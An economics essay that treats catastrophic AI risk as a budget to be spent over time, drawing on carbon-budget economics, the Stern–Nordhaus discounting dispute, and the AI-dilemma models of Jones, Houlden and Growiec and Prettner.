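| Damage, with the estimate raised 2.8 times | $34 | 2% | 56 years | 994 |

The budget of 994 billion tonnes, counted from 2015, gives a 90 per cent chance of staying below 2 °C. A price based on the usual damage estimates alone would let warming reach 2.6 °C. Van der Ploeg takes this as a sign that those estimates are too low because they leave out tipping points. The limit makes up for the omission of these points, beyond which the climate may change abruptly and irreversibly.

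Distrust of the valuation was also one of the reasons for fixing a total allowance of AI risk, but the table shows a problem with using a limit for that reason. The last two policies have the same total emissions but very different timing. If the limit is meant to account for damage that the estimates miss, correcting the estimates would give a carbon price that starts at $34 and rises slowly, whereas the limit gives one that starts at $22 and rises faster. A society could therefore choose the right total and still emit too much of it early. It could likewise take too much of its allowed AI risk early if the limit is meant to correct for undervaluing the loss from a catastrophe.

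Dietz and Venmans (2017) also find a two-part price. According to Mattauch and colleagues, Dietz and Venmans point out that postponing emissions also postpones the damage, because warming follows emissions quickly. A planner who considers only the cost of cutting emissions ignores this benefit, and so sets the price too low at first and too high later.

Lemoine and Rudik (2017) argued for the opposite change. In their model the planet warms slowly, so a society can wait decades before cutting emissions and still stay below 2 °C. Their carbon price stays near zero until 2075, then rises to a peak and falls, instead of growing steadily at the interest rate.

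Mattauch and colleagues, who include Dietz, Venmans and van der Ploeg, replied that Lemoine and Rudik's model gets the physics wrong. Most of the warming from a burst of emissions comes early. The planet responds slowly to a fixed concentration of CO2, but the concentration falls after the burst. They combined 16 standard models of CO2 absorption with 18 of warming, and in all 288 combinations the planet reached half of its 100-year warming within two years, compared with 21 years in Lemoine and Rudik's model. By standard estimates, Lemoine and Rudik's plan would lead to 3 °C of warming instead of 2 °C. With the physics corrected, the same economic model gives a price that starts at $5.60 a tonne and rises at about the interest rate. The reply seems decisive about the shape of the price path, but it is less persuasive as a case for high prices now. The starting price is still low, partly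 because the model discounts the future at 5.5 per cent a year.

Uncertainty changes how fast the carbon price should rise. The economist Christian Gollier shows that a rigid budget makes future carbon prices very uncertain. If the economy grows faster than expected or clean technology improves more slowly, the price has to rise because total emissions are fixed. Cutting emissions today to avoid paying for them later is therefore a risky investment. If carbon prices tend to be high when the economy is doing well, this investment pays off most when people least need the money, so they will want a higher expected return. The expected carbon price then has to rise faster than the safe interest rate. With an expected price of $130 in 30 years, a risk premium of two percentage points lowers today's price from $40 to $23, which allows more emissions early on. Gollier prefers this premium to the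 common proposal of a floor and ceiling on the price.

*Carbon pricing under uncertainty* similarly adjusts the interest rate for risks to economic growth and to the cost of cutting emissions. It describes the resulting rule as "cap based" rather than welfare based. The rule gives the cheapest way to stay within a limit but does not determine whether the limit is worth having.

Fitzpatrick and Kelley (2017) think such limits are a mistake. They estimate that a target like this reduces welfare by about 5 per cent because it does not adjust to changing conditions. Van der Ploeg, discussing their work, suggests that this loss may be worth accepting if a simple target gets policymakers to act.

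### What happened to the budget

So far, policymakers have not acted as the budget requires. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects that total CO2 emissions will reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. Growth in emissions has slowed to 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, from 1.7 per cent in the decade before, but keeping to the budget would have required a steep fall. Emissions from fossil fuels and cement alone may drop by 0.4 per cent in 2026, largely because the Iran conflict has disrupted oil supplies.

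Emissions account for about two thirds of the fall in the official estimate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the budget for an even chance of 1.5 °C at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. Six years later, Forster and colleagues put it 370 billion lower, although people had emitted only about 250 billion since then. Some polluting particles cool the planet, and researchers removed most of the other 120 billion because they now expect more warming as air pollution falls.

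*Global carbon emissions on track to exhaust 1.5°C budget in three years* put the remaining budget at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025. The estimate for the start of 2026 was the same, although the world had emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between, because human-induced warming had risen less than scientists expected, according to Climate Change Tracker. Estimates of past emissions change too. Carbon Brief reports that the latest figures for fossil emissions are about 0.3 billion tonnes a year higher than in the previous edition, largely because researchers now think that cement reabsorbs less CO2.

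The United Nations Environment Programme has concluded that the world can no longer avoid a substantial overshoot, in which warming exceeds 1.5 °C for a time. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that even on the programme's lowest path, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century. That path requires countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, while their current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent.

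Returning to 1.5 °C would also mean removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century. According to the Global Carbon Project, a year of removal by new methods currently offsets less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions. At that rate, removing 320 billion tonnes would take more than 140,000 years. New forests absorb far more CO2 than these methods remove, but deforestation still emits more than new forests absorb.

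### How carbon differs from catastrophic risk

People know fairly well how much carbon they have emitted but are unsure how much more they can emit within the budget. By contrast, a society can only estimate how much of its risk allowance it has used, although no discovery about AI can change the limit of 10.5 points.

The errors also differ greatly in size. Forster and colleagues give a margin of error of 8 per cent for yearly fossil emissions, though a much wider one for emissions from land use. If a government spreads a carbon budget evenly over 30 years and emissions are 8 per cent higher than it thinks, the budget lasts almost 28 years. If the hazard of AI is three times the estimate, an allowance meant for 30 years runs out after ten, possibly without anyone noticing.

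Governments chose the 1.5 °C target, just as a society would have to choose its 10 per cent. But once the temperature target is set, physics largely determines the size of the budget, and the acceptable probability of missing the target matters less. In van der Ploeg's calculations, lowering the acceptable chance of exceeding 2 °C from a third to 1 per cent cuts the budget by 38 per cent, from 1,228 to 766 billion tonnes. The same change in the acceptable chance of an AI catastrophe cuts the allowance by almost 98 per cent, from 40.5 points to 1. Nearly the whole AI allowance therefore depends on which probability is considered acceptable, and no physical measurement can narrow disagreement about that.

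A society that exceeds its carbon budget leaves extra CO2 in the air, which later generations can in principle remove. Forster and colleagues think that removal would roughly reverse the warming from a small overshoot, but that this is less certain for a large one. Some damage to ice sheets, frozen ground and coral reefs may be permanent in any case. A society that exceeds its risk allowance may suffer the catastrophe, which it cannot repair, but if it survives, the extra risk leaves no damage to undo. A broken carbon limit is therefore easier to return to than a broken risk limit, because the extra warming gives every later government a reason to bring the total back down. After a society has exceeded its risk allowance and survived, its only reason to return to the limit is an earlier promise to keep it.

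## The Stern and Nordhaus discount rates applied to the same allowance

The schedules for the risk allowance have so far used a discount rate of 5 per cent, chosen only as an illustration. The best-known dispute about the right rate comes from climate economics. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern led a review for the British government that called for immediate deep cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, whose own models favoured modest cuts at first and larger ones later, objected that Stern's conclusions depended on a discount rate close to zero. *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2006) cites a scenario from the review in which climate change costs less than 1 per cent of world output in 2050, 2.9 per cent in 2100 and 13.8 per cent in 2200. The review equates this with losing 14.4 per cent every year from now on. The figure can be that high only because the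 review gives the centuries after 2200 almost as much weight as the present one.

### Discounting welfare and discounting money

Economists discount future benefits for two reasons. Welfare may count for less simply because it comes later, and the yearly rate for this is called the pure rate of time preference. The other reason applies only to money. If people are richer in future, an extra pound will do less for them than it does for people today. A discount rate for money (r) includes both:

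r = δ + γc

δ is the pure rate, γ is consumption curvature and c is the yearly growth in consumption per person. Economists call this formula the Ramsey rule. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), which covers British public spending, uses a pure rate of 0.5 per cent, growth of 2 per cent and a curvature of 1. It adds 1 per cent for catastrophic risk, for a total of 3.5 per cent. For effects on life and health, the guidance lowers the rate to 1.5 per cent by leaving out the 2 per cent for growing wealth, because an extra year of life is worth no less to someone with a higher income.

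The risk schedule should use the pure rate (δ) because its benefits are in welfare terms, so benefit growth (g) already reflects the fact that later people are richer. A planner who counts both costs and benefits in money, using the money rate (r), gets the same schedule. If the money value of a given amount of AI progress grows at a rate v, its welfare value grows at g = v − γc. Then r − v equals δ − g, and this difference determines the schedule. Applying a money rate such as 3.5 per cent to benefits in welfare terms would count growing wealth twice.

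Setting g to zero is reasonable if a given amount of AI progress always raises consumption by the same percentage and the curvature is 1. The money value of that progress then grows as fast as consumption, but the welfare value of each pound falls at the same rate, so the two effects cancel.

### What the two rates imply

Stern used a pure rate of 0.1 per cent. Nordhaus used 1.5 per cent in the 2007 version of his climate model. With g = 0 and η = 1, the share of the allowance that a society has spent by year t is 1 − e^(−δt), which gives these schedules:

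| | Stern (0.1%) | Nordhaus (1.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate, points a year | 0.011 | 0.16 |
| Share spent in years 0–50 | 5% | 53% |
| Share spent in years 50–100 | 5% | 25% |
| Share left after 100 years | 90% | 22% |
| Half spent after | 693 years | 46 years |

For the first 193 years, the society takes less risk each year at Stern's rate than at Nordhaus's. At Stern's rate, it still has 37 per cent of its allowance after a thousand years. It is hard to believe that anyone should save that much of an AI risk allowance for people living more than a thousand years from now.

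Nordhaus made a similar objection to Stern's climate policy. He imagined that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will reduce world output by 0.01 per cent a year from 2200 onwards. By his calculation, Stern's method would justify spending about $7 trillion, or 15 per cent of world consumption at the time, to remove it. He also recalled Koopmans' warning against choosing a discount rate before seeing what it implies. Both examples count against applying Stern's rate mechanically over very long periods. They are weaker evidence that later people's welfare matters less, since they seem absurd partly because they assume we know what people will need in a thousand years.

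The choice of rate matters much less if the allowance has to last only 30 years. Yearly hazard then falls from 0.36 to 0.34 points at Stern's rate and from 0.43 to 0.28 at Nordhaus's. The society has spent half the allowance after 14.9 years at Stern's rate and after 13.3 years at Nordhaus's. Most of the difference between the two schedules therefore comes from assuming that the allowance has to last forever.

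Nordhaus's other main argument is that the pure rate should fit market behaviour. If investments return 5 per cent a year and consumption grows by 2 per cent, a curvature of 1 implies a pure rate of 3 per cent, and a curvature of 2 implies 1 per cent. Stern combined a curvature of 1 with a pure rate near zero, so his model would imply returns much lower than 5 per cent. Stern (2014) replies to such arguments in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, saying that economists have overlooked problems with the information that markets provide. This objection seems stronger for the risk allowance than for climate policy. Interest rates reveal something about how people trade their own spending now against their own spending later, but no market shows how they would share out a risk of extinction between generations.

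### Counting extinction twice

Stern thought it was wrong to give people less weight because they are born later. He discounted future welfare by 0.1 per cent a year only because humanity might not survive. Over a century, a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to 10 points, or a 9.5 per cent probability of extinction, which is almost the whole example allowance.

Using Stern's rate here can count the same risk twice. If a planner takes the 0.1 per cent to include extinction caused by AI, they discount later benefits for 10 points of hazard in the first century, although the schedule takes only 1 point of AI risk over that century. The discount rate would then treat AI risk as outside society's control, when the schedule is meant to control it. The planner can avoid this by using the discount rate only for other causes of extinction, such as an asteroid or a nuclear war, and counting the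 AI hazard separately. Stern was reasoning about dangers of that kind, so his rate is defensible if 0.1 per cent is a fair estimate for them. If it is too high, the right rate is lower. If the rate is exactly zero and benefits don't grow, an endless schedule again has no best plan.

HM Treasury's guidance describes its 1 per cent for catastrophic risk as covering disruptions such as natural disasters, plus a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with income. As an estimate of extinction risk alone, 1 per cent would be very high, at ten times Stern's figure. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study that HM Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) conclude that the figure overstates the risk of complete societal collapse, and recommend treating it purely as an adjustment for the financial risk of projects.

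Their review also shows that a disaster with survivors has the opposite effect on the discount rate. If people may be much poorer in future, an extra pound could be worth more to them, so society should save more and discount less. Freeman and Groom estimate that this lowers the rate for safe projects by half a percentage point. Before adjusting the rate for an AI catastrophe, a planner therefore has to know whether it means extinction or survival in worse conditions.

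### Reasons to use the allowance early

Impatience is the simplest reason for front-loading, and the table shows its effect. (The fact that people alive today will die gives a separate reason to discount, which matters for Bostrom's launch decision.)

AI progress can also bring lasting benefits. Suppose each year's progress brings a yearly benefit until year 100, and the society does not discount. Progress in year 10 then brings benefits for 90 years, and progress in year 60 for only 40. With η = 1, the best plan spends three quarters of the allowance in the first 50 years, compared with half if each benefit lasted only a year. This result depends on the final date. With an endless future and a constant discount rate, lasting benefits multiply the value of every year's progress by the same factor, so the schedule does not change. They would favour early risk again if early progress also made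 later progress easier.

The allowance may also lose its value before the society has used it. An unrelated disaster could end AI development, or researchers could find a way to make progress without risk. A 2 per cent yearly chance of either adds 2 percentage points to the discount rate. The society would then spend half of the allowance in 33 years at Stern's pure rate and 20 years at Nordhaus's, instead of 693 and 46 years. Even modest uncertainty about how long the allowance will be useful can therefore change the discount rate more than the choice between Stern's and Nordhaus's pure rates does.

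This argument doesn't extend to the possibility that a later government abandons the limit. That possibility isn't a reason to use the allowance early, because a government that abandons the limit can take as much risk as it likes, and any risk the society took earlier would add to that.

### What an early catastrophe destroys

The strongest reason for waiting is that an early catastrophe takes away more years of life. Suppose a single step carries the whole 10 per cent risk, and the society can take it now or in 50 years. Taking it now adds a 10 per cent chance of losing the first 50 years, which would be safe if the society waited. Without discounting, this reduces expected welfare by a tenth of 50 years' worth, or five years' worth. At Nordhaus's rate the reduction is about 3.5 years' worth. The length of the future after year 50 makes no difference, because the society faces the same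 10 per cent chance of losing it either way.

Waiting also means going without the step's benefits for 50 years. If the step would raise yearly welfare by a proportion b, acting now gives an expected 0.9 × (1 + b) of a normal year's welfare in each of those years, and waiting gives 1. The two are equal when b is 1/9, so the society should act now only if the step would make life at least 11 per cent better throughout that period. For people who are already well off, a gain that large would probably take a much larger percentage increase in income.

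The discount rate does not affect this threshold, because the losses and gains from acting early fall in the same years and discounting shrinks both equally. The Stern and Nordhaus rates therefore give the same threshold. This holds if the step is equally dangerous at both dates and brings the same benefits after year 50.

The discount rate matters far more for whether to accept the risk at all than for how to schedule it. If welfare stays at today's level, the discounted value of the whole future is about 1,000 years of present welfare at Stern's rate and 67 years at Nordhaus's. A 10 per cent chance of losing that future is therefore an expected loss of 100 years of present welfare at Stern's rate and less than seven at Nordhaus's. The schedules in the table leave out this loss. A planner who included it at Stern's rate might well leave most of the allowance unspent, so a low discount rate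 may be a better argument for a smaller total than for a slower schedule.

### Fairness to later generations

Giving later people equal weight doesn't necessarily mean giving each generation an equal share of the risk. People born after year 100 face 22 per cent of the total hazard under Nordhaus's schedule and 90 per cent under Stern's, and under Nordhaus's they could still inherit most of the benefits of AI. If they could choose, they might prefer their ancestors to have taken the risk, provided the ancestors survived. But anyone who never lives because of an early catastrophe gets none of those benefits, and later people have no say in the decision.

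Nordhaus also points out that equal weighting is only one view of what generations owe each other. Another view would require each generation to leave its successors at least as much wealth, knowledge and natural resources as it received, which would allow many discount rates. This requirement could justify early risk if the survivors end up richer, but it is much harder to apply when the decision may leave no successors.

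Following Stern's review, HM Treasury asks British officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference for projects that last more than 50 years. They must then explain the difference between the results. The Treasury's reason is that pure time preference could otherwise justify large and irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. For the risk allowance, replacing Stern's rate with Nordhaus's moves about 5 points of hazard from later generations' time into the first 50 years.

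### What experts and governments use

Expert opinion mostly falls between the two pure rates. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018) and found a median pure rate of 0.5 per cent and a mean of 1.1 per cent, though the most common answer was zero. Freeman and Groom ran a new survey in January and February 2026, open to anyone but aimed mainly at academics. Most respondents thought the official rate should reflect how society values the future, not what the money could earn elsewhere. Based on the responses and other evidence, Freeman and Groom recommended keeping the pure rate at 0.5 per cent. At that rate, a society would spend 22 per cent of its risk allowance in 50 years and half in 139 years.

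Official headline rates are much higher because they apply to money and usually include an adjustment for risk. The University of York (2026) announced that the British government has since lowered its rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent, and EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) dates the formal response to 28 October. In the United States, the 2023 federal guidelines used 2 per cent, but *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) notes that the government withdrew them in January 2025. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, the withdrawal brought back the 2003 rates of 3 per cent for effects on consumption and 7 per cent for effects on investment. PRIA's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026) gives a separate rate of 3.25 per cent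 for dams and other federal water projects for the year to September 2026.

The next table shows how quickly a society would spend half of its allowance if it wrongly used these figures as pure rates.

| Official rate | Half spent after |
|---|---|
| 2% (US guidelines of 2023) | 35 years |
| 3% (UK after the 2026 review; US consumption) | 23 years |
| 3.25% (US water projects) | 21 years |
| 7% (US investment) | 10 years |

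### Do rates for roads and dams suit extinction?

Discounting a road's benefits assumes that the road will barely affect the country's growth rate, but AI could change that rate. Under the Ramsey rule, with a pure rate of 0.5 per cent and a curvature of 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, and £100 in 30 years is worth £48 today. If AI raised growth to 10 per cent, the discount rate would be 10.5 per cent and the same £100 would be worth only £5. Such a low value is reasonable for a little extra money in a very rich society, but discounting that society's survival in the same way would be a serious mistake.

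Freeman and Groom accept that a standard discount rate doesn't suit every case. They recommend calculating welfare effects directly for major projects that could transform the economy, and for effects more than 125 years away. A limit on catastrophic AI risk meets both conditions. The direct calculation still needs a pure rate of time preference, so it doesn't settle the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus, but it separates the choice of that rate from assumptions about growth and financial risk.

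They also recommend a lower rate of 1.5 per cent for projects that act as insurance against disaster, possibly including pandemic protection and defence. Insurance deserves a lower rate because it pays out when people are poor and need the money most. This reasoning applies to preparations that would help the survivors of an AI disaster. Measures that prevent extinction are different, because they benefit people only in futures where humanity survives, and those people may be very rich.

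## Jones's AI dilemma: when greater wealth should end the risk-taking

Every schedule so far started from a total risk of 10 per cent that the society had already fixed. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) instead asks when a society should stop using AI that makes it much richer but might kill everyone, and the total risk follows from the answer.

The working paper behind the article, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), contains a simple model in which AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year it runs. Jones admits that he made up the risk figure. The growth figure is a generous assumption, at five times the long-run American rate.

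### The stopping rule

Let C be consumption per person as a multiple of today's level, G its yearly growth while AI runs, and u(C) the welfare in a year of life. After T years of AI, consumption is e^(GT), and the chance that humanity is still there is e^(−hT). Growth ends when the society switches AI off, so expected welfare is proportional to

e^(−hT)·u(e^(GT)).

Running AI for slightly longer makes survivors richer. For each extra year of running, they gain about G·C of consumption, which adds G·C·u′(C) to welfare in every later year. The cost is a chance h of losing u(C) in every later year. The society should stop when the two are equal, which means

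L = u(C)/(C·u′(C)) = G/h.

L is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times the $40,000 Jones uses for average yearly consumption. L therefore starts at 6, and the society should run AI until L reaches 10, which is the 10 per cent growth rate divided by the 1 per cent hazard.

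How long that takes depends on the consumption curvature (γ), which measures how fast the welfare value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Jones uses u(C) = ū + C^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln C when γ is 1, and sets the constant ū so that L is 6 today.

| Curvature (γ) | Value of a year of life (L) | Consumption when L = 10 | Years of AI | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
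| 1 | 6 + ln C | 54.6 times today's | 40.0 | 33.0% |
| 2 | 7C − 1 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 6.5C² − 0.5 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2.4% |

These figures agree with Jones's table, which rounds the probabilities to 33, 4 and 2 per cent. If the hazard is instead 2 per cent a year, the ratio of growth to hazard is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society should never start, whatever the curvature.

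The discount rate doesn't appear in the rule, because Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

Strictly, the simple model doesn't set a schedule for taking risk. If we read T as calendar years, the society takes 1 point of hazard a year from the first day and then stops completely. The risk doesn't decline smoothly, as it would under Hotelling's rule, because AI in this model has no benefit curvature. Running AI at half speed would halve both the growth and the hazard, so the society would reach the same wealth at the same total risk, only later.

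### What a 10 per cent limit would change

With γ = 1, the planner wants to use 40 points of hazard, but a limit of 10.5 points means stopping AI after ten and a half years. Consumption is then 2.9 times today's level, compared with the 55 times it would reach without the limit. The society still keeps about half of the gain in expected welfare while taking less than a third of the risk, because the early years of AI bring the largest net benefit. When the allowance runs out, L is 7.05, so another year of AI would raise consumption by 10 per cent at an expected loss worth 7.05 per cent. The difference, almost 3 per cent of yearly consumption, is the scarcity rent of one more point.

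With γ = 2, the planner uses only 4.5 points and leaves 6 unused, so the scarcity rent is zero and the limit has no effect unless someone treats it as a target. A society that used all 10.5 points would have expected welfare 0.2 per cent lower than if it had never switched AI on.

Better AI would not make this planner want to use the rest of the allowance. With γ = 2 and L starting at 6, no combination of growth and hazard in the simple model justifies more than about 5.6 percentage points of risk. A higher ratio of growth to hazard makes each point more productive, but people then need fewer points to become so rich that more wealth hardly matters. For γ = 1.5 the maximum is 10.2 points, so a 10 per cent limit matters only when γ is about 1.5 or lower.

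Whether the limit has any effect therefore depends on γ, and there is no agreement on its value. HM Treasury's discount rate assumes a γ of 1. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider 1.5 realistic, based on estimates of how individuals behave. Such estimates come from choices about saving, work and ordinary financial risks, so they may not apply to a society 55 times as rich as today's.

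### Growing benefits against falling marginal utility

The planner's reason for stopping depends on γ, the curvature of utility. Suppose we measure welfare so that a year of life today is worth 6 and a 1 per cent rise in today's consumption is worth 0.01 a year. With γ = 1, the planner stops because people have more to lose. The welfare at risk has grown from 6 to 10 by the time the planner stops, while a further 10 per cent rise in consumption is worth the same at any level of wealth. With γ = 2, the planner stops mainly because people have less to gain. The value of a 10 per cent rise in consumption has fallen by 36 per cent, while the welfare at risk has risen only from 6 to 6.4.

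The second effect also changes how a society should spread a fixed allowance over time. If the money value of a given amount of AI progress grows at b a year and consumption at G, welfare benefits grow, as before, at

g = b − γG.

If b is 10 per cent and G is 8 per cent, consumption doubles in about nine years, and the same AI progress is then worth 2.4 times as much money. If γ is 1, each pound brings half as much welfare as before, so the progress adds 1.2 times as much welfare. If γ is 2, each pound brings a quarter as much, so the progress adds only 0.6 times as much.

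The basic schedule makes yearly hazard grow at (g − δ)/η. With a discount rate (δ) of 2 per cent and a benefit curvature (η) of 1, this gives:

| Curvature (γ) | Growth in welfare benefits (g) | Change in yearly hazard | Half of the allowance spent after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% a year | none | 15 years, if it must last 30 |
| 2 | −6% a year | −8% a year | 8.7 years |
| 3 | −14% a year | −16% a year | 4.3 years |

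The first row needs a final date because g equals δ. In the other rows, the society front-loads its risk heavily even though the money value of AI progress doubles every seven years. Anyone who argues for saving the allowance because AI will be more useful later has to show that its usefulness will grow more than γ times as fast as consumption.

Faster growth alone doesn't show this. If b and G rise together, g is (1 − γ)G, so when γ is above 1, faster growth is a reason to take risks earlier. Faster growth also adds little to how long Jones's planner would run AI. With γ = 2, raising growth from 10 to 30 per cent a year extends the run from 4.5 to 5 years, although consumption by the end is 4.4 times today's level instead of 1.6 times.

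These results depend on a ceiling to welfare. When γ is above 1, welfare cannot exceed ū, even with infinite consumption. If γ is 2, ū is 7, compared with welfare of 6 today. Tom Houlden, an economist who has extended Jones's model, passes on Philip Trammell's objection that new products may raise the ceiling. An infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine. If AI keeps inventing things that people value, welfare could rise far above 7, which would weaken the case for stopping after a few years. This seems an especially serious problem for a model of AI, since Jones expects AI to speed up growth by speeding up invention.

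Jones also points out that poorer people should accept more risk. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption. That person would want to start AI at any hazard below 4 per cent a year, compared with 1.7 per cent for the average American. At a hazard of 1 per cent, they would want to run it for 11.5 years, compared with 4.5 for the average American. So people with the same preferences but different levels of consumption would disagree about when to stop.

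### Growth without AI, and the corrected pauses

Jones's society has no growth without AI, which makes AI look better than it should. Houlden (2024), in a forum post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, lets consumption grow by 2 per cent a year whenever AI is off, and spreads the risk over the years AI runs. With a curvature of 1.01, the best running time falls from 37 to 15 years. At higher curvatures, the society should not start AI at all if it brings 10 per cent growth and a hazard of 1 per cent.

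The change is large for two reasons. AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth, so the ratio of added growth to hazard is 8 instead of 10. A catastrophe would also destroy a future in which people would have got richer without AI. With γ = 1, that future growth raises the value of a year of life by 0.02/δ, so the planner stops after 15 years at a discount rate δ of 4 per cent and after ten years at 2 per cent. The ten-year plan carries a total risk of 9.5 per cent, so it is unaffected by a 10 per cent limit, which would have cut Jones's 40 years to ten and a half. With γ = 2, the loss from the first year of AI exceeds the gain at any discount rate below 7 per cent.

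Houlden also asks whether the society should wait while AI becomes safer. In one case, AI would bring 30 per cent growth, and its hazard starts at 1 per cent a year and falls by 10 per cent for each year of delay. Houlden originally recommended pauses of 5 or 13 years for curvatures close to 1, with the longer pause at a lower discount rate, and no pause for higher curvatures. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had settled on local optima instead of the best pause overall. Results from new code show that pauses are worthwhile in more cases, but the post still contains the original table.

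The correction matters because the table seemed to show that people who gain little from extra wealth should never wait. Repeating the calculation for γ = 2 gives a best pause of about 5 years at a discount rate of 4 per cent and 14 years at 2 per cent. With the 14-year pause, the hazard has fallen to 0.25 per cent a year by the time AI starts. The society then runs AI for six years and takes 1.5 points of risk in total. Without a pause, it would take 2.4 points and stop at a much lower level of wealth.

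### If AI also lengthens life

In Jones's second model, the society makes a single choice instead of setting a stopping date. It can adopt AI permanently, at a one-off risk of extinction, or do without it and grow by 2 per cent a year. The next table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
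| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, infinite wealth justifies barely more risk than 10 per cent growth does. Cutting yearly mortality from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises the acceptable risk almost sixfold. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", so the gain from longer life doesn't shrink as people get richer.

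We can see where the figures come from by ignoring consumption. Jones discounts by 1 per cent a year, and mortality adds another 1 per cent, so a steady stream of welfare is worth 1/0.02, or 50, years of welfare. Halving mortality raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A society could accept a 25 per cent chance of losing those 67 years and still expect 50. The small gain from higher consumption accounts for the rest.

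A 10 per cent limit would therefore make no difference at γ = 2 if AI only made people richer, but it would rule out many worthwhile gambles if AI also doubled their lifespans. For growth alone, the cutoff equals the limit when γ is about 1.5.

Longer life justifies even more risk when the discount rate is lower. When Jones puts more weight on later generations, a planner with γ = 2 who expects both infinite consumption and halved mortality accepts a risk of up to 91 per cent. Most of this increase comes from assuming that the birth rate stays the same, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. In a variant with a fixed number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

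Both results treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that this could lower the cutoffs. The assumption matters most when the benefit of AI is longer life, because the trade is then entirely between a risk of extinction and the deaths of individuals.

### Why another planner accepts only 0.28 per cent

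Growiec and Prettner consider a planner who faces a similar choice. If the planner accepts the gamble, advanced AI takes over all important decisions, and with some probability its goals conflict with human welfare and everyone dies at once. Otherwise consumption grows by 30 per cent a year instead of 1.75 per cent. With γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner accepts the gamble only if the probability of extinction is below 0.28 per cent. (One passage in their paper misprints this as 0.0028 per cent.) With γ = 1 and everything else unchanged, the limit is 45 per cent.

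A 10 per cent allowance is about 36 times the 0.28 per cent figure, but it is below the roughly 16 per cent that Jones's formula gives with the same growth, discount rate and curvature. Nearly the whole gap between 0.28 and 16 per cent comes from the value placed on a year of life.

Jones chooses the constant ū to match what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. Growiec and Prettner instead use u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), which has no constant to adjust and makes life worth nothing at a consumption of 1. Their results fit a present consumption of about 47,000. With γ = 1.5, welfare today is then 1.99 out of a possible 2, compared with 6 out of a possible 8 in Jones's version. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, instead of Jones's 6. People in Growiec and Prettner's version therefore have almost nothing to gain from more consumption, and even infinite wealth would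 justify a risk of only 0.36 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner intend C to measure consumption relative to the minimum needed to survive. A figure of 47,000 looks more like yearly consumption in dollars, which would put that minimum at one dollar a year. With a minimum of $500, the same calculation gives a highest acceptable risk of 6.4 per cent. The figure of 0.28 per cent is therefore weak evidence that a careful society would refuse a risk of several per cent. Valuing a year of life at 430 years of consumption also puts it far above any value implied by what people pay for safety.

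Growiec and Prettner also consider later catastrophes. Their planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If extinction would come after 50 years, and the immediate risk is only 0.003 per cent, the planner would accept a probability of up to 1.2 per cent. These two answers are almost equal after discounting at 3 per cent a year, which reduces a certain loss in 196 years to 0.28 per cent of its size and a 1.2 per cent chance of that loss in 50 years to nearly the same figure. The planner's willingness to accept certain extinction in two centuries may therefore reflect a strange discount rate rather than a tolerable plan.

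### Paying for a lower hazard

In Jones's first model, the society can only switch AI on or off. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, assumes that AI development continues and asks how much to spend on making it safer. A person compares the consumption given up now with the better chance of living out the rest of their life, and counts nothing for later generations. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

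s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones thinks it is at least 0.01. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 per cent and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, so the society should spend about that share of its income.

The full calculation suggests spending much more. In the central case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best share to spend is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. When Jones draws the uncertain inputs at random, the best share averages above 8 per cent, though it is zero if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 per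 cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent.

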